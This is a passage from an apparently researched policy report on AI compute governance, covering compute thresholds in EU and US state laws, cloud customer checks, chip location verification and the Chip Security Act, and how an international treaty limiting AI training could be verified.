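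The state laws are less specific. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the compute total in SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The definition doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning includes generating the attempts that the model learns from. Suppose a model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP before reinforcement learning and 5 × 10^25 during it. If generating attempts took four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute, as in the INTELLECT-2 run, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 with the attempts and 8 × 10^25 without them. The natural reading includes the attempts, but a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the reading that excludes them.

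A compute threshold can also miss large modifications to someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore put 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning into that model without taking on those duties, even though a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the EU threshold.

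### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would follow under three assumptions about investment and the number of developers.

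| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

If past trends continued, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would go from the frontier in 2025 to average among notable models in 2030.

So far the number seems to be growing slowly. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put it at a handful, which is closer to the lowest projection than to the middle one. However, developers publish so little that outsiders can't count reliably. When Epoch AI has to infer training compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

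The number of companies also grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made 19 of them. A regulator that checks each company's procedures once a year could keep up more easily than one that examines every model.

Raising the threshold would keep the number down, but models as capable as those that once worried lawmakers would drop out of the law. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute. If the threshold stays the same, though, it gradually covers start-ups.

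SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have raised its effective compute threshold automatically as computation got cheaper. Its later versions covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million to train. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation each year, $100 million buys 2.6 times as much after three years. The rising threshold would have protected small companies from the law but also exempted increasingly capable models.

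### Powerful models below the threshold

The best evidence against the American threshold is probably Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless Anthropic counts compute differently from the states, these models are not "frontier models" under any of the three state laws, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for them. It would still need a safety framework if its largest models exceeded the threshold, but the framework would have to cover only those models.

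Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. OpenAI is thought to have used less compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI knows which side of the American threshold these two models fall on, but the public has no way to check, and outside estimates conflict. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from test scores. A later comparison put GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would mean GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26.

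Inference is a harder problem because it can make a model more capable after its training compute has been counted. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute for inference can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much for training, until the gains level off. If that held for a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with anything from 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of the American threshold of 10^26, to 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. With current methods, the gains often stop before inference compute has increased that much.

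Such an increase would be far too expensive for a chat service, but someone with one important question could afford it. A single H100 running at 5% of its peak speed would take about two days to do ten thousand times the computation needed for a thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B. Ord worries most about uses such as weapons design, where a few good answers could be enough. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked federal one addresses inference. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks, but only for models that the law already covers.

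Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model, and generating 20 billion tokens of answers with Llama 3.1 405B would add only 0.16% of the EU threshold to the student's total. According to JD Supra, New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final version leaves out this provision, and California's law never had it.

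### Using the threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these objections. They reply that thresholds only need to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that other methods can then determine how dangerous those models are. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for screening but insufficient alone.

The EU AI Act fits this description fairly well. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and obey the rules while the Commission decides. Its safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can change the threshold or add other measures without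 a new act of parliament.

The American thresholds are much closer to being the whole test. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and the three laws' definitions contain no procedure for adding it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The reply that compute is only a filter is therefore a better defense of the European law than of the American ones. A filter should also be set low, so that officials hear about the models they may need to examine and can then excuse the harmless ones.

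### Alternatives

A law could apply to any model that shows certain abilities in tests, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This measures the danger more directly than compute does and would cover distilled models. Ord suggests that such tests should assume a large inference budget, since a quick answer may understate what the model can do. But the tests require a finished model, so they can't replace a notice before training. They would also cost small developers money unless the law first used another criterion to decide which models to test, and compute is an obvious choice.

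Ord also considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference. It would cover many models that the current US threshold misses. But most recent language models reason before they answer, so it might also cover a large part of the industry.

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. This would work well for laboratories that keep their best models for internal use, because regulators could look at everything the company does. The EU's duties, by contrast, depend on a company placing a model on the European market. The state laws do consider a company's revenue, but their $500 million test only narrows the group that the compute threshold has already selected.

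Revenue is also an odd measure of danger. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this with the revenue test. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the first version but would not be under the second. Spending on AI research and computing would be a better trigger, because a company has to spend that money before it can build anything dangerous, whether or not it has customers.

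Rules could also apply when people use a model. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. The methods work best when the provider cooperates, and none was adequate against a capable government running its own models. Users who fine-tune a model can also remove the safeguards inside it. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run. Rules on use would help with closed models that run on a company's servers, but would do little about an open-weight model on a private machine.

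## Can cloud companies and the chips themselves enforce rules?

Laws with compute thresholds rely on developers to measure and report their own compute honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the figures. A government could ask cloud companies, which already keep detailed records for billing. It could also require hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or server that report or limit its use. Most of these are years away. The main exception is a check on a chip's location, which Nvidia already offers and which a bill before Congress could make compulsory for exports.

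### What compute providers know about their customers

"Know-your-customer" rules, which come from banking, would require a computing provider to find out who a customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The revoked Executive Order 14110 directed American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models. The November 2026 export rule has since given data centres abroad a reason to check who owns their customers.

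Besides a customer's name and payments, a cloud provider knows how many chips the customer has, what kind they are, how they are connected, how long they run, how much electricity they draw and how much data they exchange. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues, who studied how cloud companies could help regulators, rated the use of such records "highly feasible".

Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari also describes, want each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and give a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's code or data. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, takes about 70 million chip-hours, and a warning at half the threshold would come at 35 million. But the provider doesn't know how efficiently the customer's software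 uses the chips. At peak speed, 28 million chip-hours would complete the run, so a cautious regulator would set the warning well below 28 million.

Chip-hours also don't show whether a cluster was training a model or answering customers' questions. Software can often distinguish the two from patterns in power use, network traffic and memory use, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at 95% accuracy, half the software's alarms would be false if one large job in twenty were training and it made mistakes equally often in both directions. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work. Reinforcement learning may be hard to recognise even without a disguise, because most of its chip time can go to generating text, as in an ordinary chat service.

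A cloud provider would have to read the customer's work to learn what a model was trained on or whether it passed a safety test. Heim and colleagues concluded that such detailed checks were "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data".

A provider that finds a violation can suspend the account at once, as cloud companies already do with customers who break their terms. Suspension would affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their compute, but not Google or Meta when they train on their own chips. A provider that depends on a single AI company for much of its revenue may also hesitate to investigate or report that customer unless the law penalizes it for failing to report violations.

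Customers can also split a run between providers. Kryś and colleagues worry about this "compute structuring." Someone who divided 70 million chip-hours equally among three providers would use about 23 million at each and stay below a warning threshold of 35 million. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs. To detect this, providers would probably have to pool their records through a government office, since they wouldn't want to show their customer lists to competitors. The customer could still go to a country without such rules.

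Governments can also ask chipmakers who their buyers are. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. The article also reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed the machines had first gone to a customer in Malaysia. A list of buyers would have included that customer but would not have shown where the servers went next.

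### Measuring how far away a chip is

Location verification would help with cases like this. The most promising method works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

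- At the speed of light: 5 × 300 = 1,500 km
- Through optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond: 5 × 200 = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of the server however the signal travelled, and within about 1,000 km if it went by fibre. If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out a chip in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away and would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves very little, because a congested network can delay the answer from a chip in the next building, so the servers have to be fairly close to the data centres they check.

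Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other.

Checking a chip's location should be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne for the think tank IAPS, found that software could do it on chips in the near future. Ansari reports their estimate as less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That is at most $12.5 million a year, about the price of 300 Nvidia B300 chips. New servers may not be needed, since a successful demonstration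 on H100s used Google's ordinary cloud service.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise tells Tavenner (2026) how he and other CSET researchers compared timed replies with inspections in person, by video and by mail, inventory software, and other ways of locating chips, such as GPS. They judged only timed replies and in-person inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

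Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. The leads would help BIS, which had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank that supports the checks. But one officer could not follow up many leads, so BIS would also need more staff.

Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than twice as much computing capacity abroad as they have in smuggled chips. These rented chips would pass a location check because they are where they are supposed to be, so only a check on the data centre's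 customers could reveal who is using them.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's version is called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that customers install on their servers and that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses this data and communication delays to assess where the chips are. It works with chips from the H100's generation onward, but provides signed proof of a chip's identity only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

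On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, compared with the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia could also drop the requirement later, unless a law prevented it.

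The Chip Security Act could be that law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

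Nvidia used to resist such measures. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The announcement about neoclouds supports his account, since a company is unlikely to require its customers to use a tool it considers infeasible.

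The Act will probably pass. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland's sources expected the final text within days and said it had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century.

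How much the Act achieves will depend on the Commerce Department. According to Eastland, the department could accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, but the CSET researchers found that inventory software was not secure enough. The committee's version also allowed "periodic" in-person audits. Rehman objects that these could be announced in advance, which would let a company move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

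### Licences, usage records and slower links

Features that do more than locate a chip are further from being ready. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working: "near-term" (needs engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but has no working prototype), or "speculative" (nobody has a clear way to build it).

| Mechanism | What it would show or do | Ansari's rating |
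|---|---|---|
| Providers' records | How many chips each customer uses, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Customer checks | Who the customer is and who owns it | Near-term |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Licences that expire | Slow or stop a chip if nobody renews its licence | Requires R&D |
| Signed records of use | How much computation a chip did, and what kind | Requires R&D |
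| Limits on linking chips | Prevent buyers from combining chips into a large cluster | Speculative inside the chip; near-term outside it |

Expiring licences would let a government enforce an export rule after a chip is sold. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A design by James Petrie, a compute security expert, gives the chip a usage allowance that shrinks as it computes. To refill it, the owner needs a new licence, which the chip accepts only if its digital signature is valid. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip.

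Some of the technology for enforcing rules on chips already exists. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence, and the H100 already has built-in keys and verifies that Nvidia has signed its internal software. Petrie's design would add thousands of small security circuits to each chip, using less than 1% of its area. But the H100's protections were meant to keep a cloud company's customers away from each other's data, not to stop an owner with physical access from tampering with the chip.

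Signed records would show what a chip has done, and a regulator could in principle use them to check how much computation a developer used without seeing the model. The H100 already counts its operations, memory use and data exchanges. These counters help engineers find faults, but Ansari considers them a weak basis for enforcement because software can access them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure beside the AI chip, where it could monitor everything that goes in and out. Nobody has built one, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

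Even a perfect counter on one chip provides little information about a training run. Each of 32,000 chips sharing a run of 10^26 FLOP would record about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a chip doing other work over the same period might record just as many. Someone has to combine the records and show which ones belong to the same run. One proposal is for each chip to save a short code at intervals, calculated from the weights it holds at that moment. An inspector could compare the codes with the developer's account of the training. Methods for doing this securely and with little overhead are still at the research stage, although proposals for agreements between rival states depend heavily on them.

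Limits on linking chips would allow fast communication only within an approved group. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside the group. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B give a rough idea of the effect, assuming each group is a server with eight chips and the limit applies to each chip. Tensor parallelism, which causes the heaviest traffic, would not slow down because it stays inside the server. But each chip also sends about 14 gigabytes to other servers during an update, which would take 14 seconds instead of a fraction of a second. A six-second update would then take about 20 seconds, and a 67-day run would take more than seven months.

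That would hurt a company racing to release the best model but would not stop one willing to wait. Having the 128 copies of the model exchange results only every 30 updates would remove most of the delay, though the finished model would be somewhat worse. A limit strict enough to prevent this might also interfere with ordinary scientific computing, and Ansari found no published analysis of where to set it.

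Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters and similar features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, which would be 2032 at the earliest. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will by then take about 2.4 × 10^23, or 76 H100s running for three months. Chips with these features could still help governments oversee the largest training runs of the 2030s. But to stop anyone from reproducing today's best models, governments would have to restrict clusters small enough for a university department.

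### Tampering, older chips and trust

Someone who has smuggled a chip can take it apart. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker might extract the chip's secret key, which would let another device answer in its place. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because a government laboratory could probably defeat it on one chip but would find it impractical to repeat this on thousands. The greater danger is therefore a flaw planted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip. Location checks can also be useful without being tamper-proof, because a chip that stops answering gives investigators a reason to look into it. However, many chips will stop answering for innocent reasons, such as a fault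 or a move to storage.

Security features can create new weaknesses. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies this, and has argued that back doors and "kill switches" in chips are bad ideas. Transformer replies that checking a chip's location by timing its responses requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. That is a good answer for location checks, but not for expiring licences, which are meant to let someone slow or stop a chip remotely. An attack on the licensing service could slow honest customers' chips as well as smuggled ones.

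Chips already sold are a problem mainly for features that need new hardware. Software can add other features to some of these chips, as the H100 demonstration showed, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. How much older chips matter depends on what a government wants to prevent. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 6% of it in three years, so they will matter little at the frontier. But until they wear out, there will be plenty of unmonitored chips for anyone trying to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

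On privacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that a location check reveals nothing about a customer's models or data. It adds that chip operators already track measures such as power use and temperature, and that the data companies such as Nvidia collect on their own customers is far more invasive than an approximate location. That is a fair defense of location checks, but it is less reassuring about Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia both kinds of information. Records of how chips are used would reveal even more. Ansari describes ways to prove a claim about a training run without revealing its details, but expects any gain in privacy to reduce certainty.

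Foreign buyers may not want chips that an American company or agency can track. Transformer raises the possibility that they would turn to Huawei, which would leave the United States with less control than before. For now they have little choice, because Huawei makes few chips and most of them will probably stay in China. The risk will grow as Huawei's memory shortage eases later in the decade, around when chips with licences or secure counters could first reach the market.

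## Could countries verify a limit on AI by watching compute?

A country that limits its own AI development may fall behind rivals that carry on, and the danger it feared may still come from abroad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept a serious limit unless they can check that others obey it. Each side would need to show that it complies without giving away its models, code and data, and to catch serious cheating by others soon enough to respond.

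Existing methods could provide some assurance about the largest training runs if both sides let inspectors in. Some researchers want much lower limits, which would require governments to find clusters of a few hundred chips.

### A draft treaty

Treaty proposals often borrow from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto decisions by its technical staff.

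| Limit | What it applies to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Training a new model | Banned above this |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above this |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Needs approval above this |
| 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster of chips | Must be registered and monitored above this |

The main limit, 10^24 FLOP of training compute, is very low. Meta used 38 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute.

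Developers could train smaller models with permission. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, they would first have to show inspectors all their code and data, and they could use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Covenant-72B, which strangers trained together over the internet, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and would have needed this approval.

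Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and register them. It would then give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is probably the easiest part because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones.

Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size is also slow. If it runs at half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would take:

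- 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP
- 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP
- 2 years to reach 10^24 FLOP

The two-year wait makes it impractical to break the main ban on unregistered chips. But someone could pass the limit on further training of existing models in under three months, so the register can't enforce that limit alone. (Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and would take longer.)

A group might also link many small clusters over the internet. To make this harder, the draft limits an unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, that restricts the group to models of up to about 80 billion parameters if every site must hold a full copy. The limit is much less effective against methods that give each site only a few of the model's layers.

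Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Governments would then have to monitor gaming computers. The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general AI. Counting chips would do little to detect this research, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could watch for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A lasting limit on compute thus depends on a research ban that may be harder to verify than the limit.

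### Finding the data centres

Epoch AI's public database shows how much outsiders can find without legal powers. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites. By 3 December, the estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* was 46%, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

The search for a data centre usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a rumour. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Researchers can estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling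 fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI at first misidentified the type of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Many sites below 100 megawatts go unnoticed, although a 100-megawatt site could hold 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those in Abilene. Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show who is using it.

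Images are most useful when there is a public promise to compare them with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. The report also describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. A government hiding a data centre would publish no permits and might build underground.

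Intelligence agencies have more sources than Epoch AI does, and Scher and colleagues think they could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think clusters are to find, and how long each cluster would take to break the treaty's main ban at the speed they assume.

| Hidden cluster | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
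|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |

Governments have other ways to find small clusters at home, such as sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with data centre technicians. These work if the government is trying to comply. If it is cheating, other countries have to rely on spies, defectors and inspections. They would also lack an accurate count of existing chips, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips China has.

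A higher limit would be far easier to police. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. But that limit would allow models much more capable than the ones Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

### Checking declared chips without exposing secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system in which every country declares its large clusters and what it runs on them. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work happened and broke no rules, and that nobody did undeclared work on either the known chips or hidden ones. A country that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so a very good method for one of them achieves little without the others.

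A "trusted cluster" could let inspectors check a training run without seeing the model:

1. The developer saves its weights at intervals during training.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random, and the developer loads the starting weights, data and code for those stretches onto a small separate cluster.
3. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the weights the developer saved.
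4. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the room.

The inspecting country supplies and protects the chips, so it can trust the answer. The developer's country controls the cables and searches people as they leave, so it can be confident that nobody has taken the weights. A dishonest developer might still be able to fake records of training that never took place, and researchers have not fully worked out how to detect this.

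Inspectors could look for undeclared work by measuring how much power the chips draw, estimating the total computation and subtracting what the developer declared. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover every check.

| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Existing versions are probably hackable |
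| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computation, alongside repeated training | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Already in use |

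Verification methods that rely on people are ready first because they need no new equipment. Training a leading model also involves many potential witnesses. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and AI systems are taking over work that used to require more people.

The technical layers work well enough for some cooperative uses. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which security features in chips kept safety tests confidential. Rival governments would have much more reason than these partners to attack such a system. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.

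Inspectors would also need to measure compute precisely. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 5,000 H100s would do nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, about forty times the draft treaty's limit. One percent of the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis could break that limit in about 19 hours, so an inspector whose measurements were off by 1% for a day could miss the violation.

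Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't verify what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. Inspectors can already confirm that a cluster is off with little new technology, so a harsh treaty might be easier to verify than a mild one. But it would also be much more expensive, because the chips that were switched off could no longer serve customers.

### Telling training from inference

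Most people would more readily accept a ban on training new models if they could keep using the old ones. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a model from running one on identical chips. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, since ordinary training sends much more data between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could check the cables without looking at any customer's conversations.

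Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because much of it is inference. A developer could cheat by generating millions of attempts at programming problems in a data centre licensed to serve customers, then moving the text elsewhere and training on it. Distributed training methods that exchange data less often also weaken the slow-cable approach. Software that classifies work by its power use or network traffic can help inspectors decide where to look, but Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to verify detailed rules about what a developer may train or run.

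Some inference may also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that it is easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't helping to design its successor. In 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. That is harder to assume now that OpenAI's researchers are spending rapidly growing sums on AI agents. Verifying a treaty that controlled such work would require monitoring what the models write, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

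### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear agreements show that hostile governments will sometimes accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment or material. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years. They could weigh lorries and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factories.

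AI chips suit this approach in some ways because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a few companies control their supply. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment for chips should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering may be possible but must leave evidence. Taiwan makes most of the chips, and there is a precedent for including it even though China disputes its status. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

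The biggest difference is that the same AI chips can be used for both ordinary and banned work. A data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and run a banned training job in the afternoon without any visible change outside. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh uranium afterwards to see if any is missing, but computation leaves no such material to check, so AI inspectors need continuous monitoring or reliable records. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach a cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That is fast enough to catch people moving chips, but a large site could complete a banned run in about a day.

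Catching a violation late is also worse with AI than with nuclear weapons. Seizing a country's uranium stops it from making more bombs, but seizing its chips doesn't remove a model it has already trained, which someone may have copied onto a hard drive and sent abroad.

Technical progress also weakens a fixed limit on compute, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model almost every year. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then.

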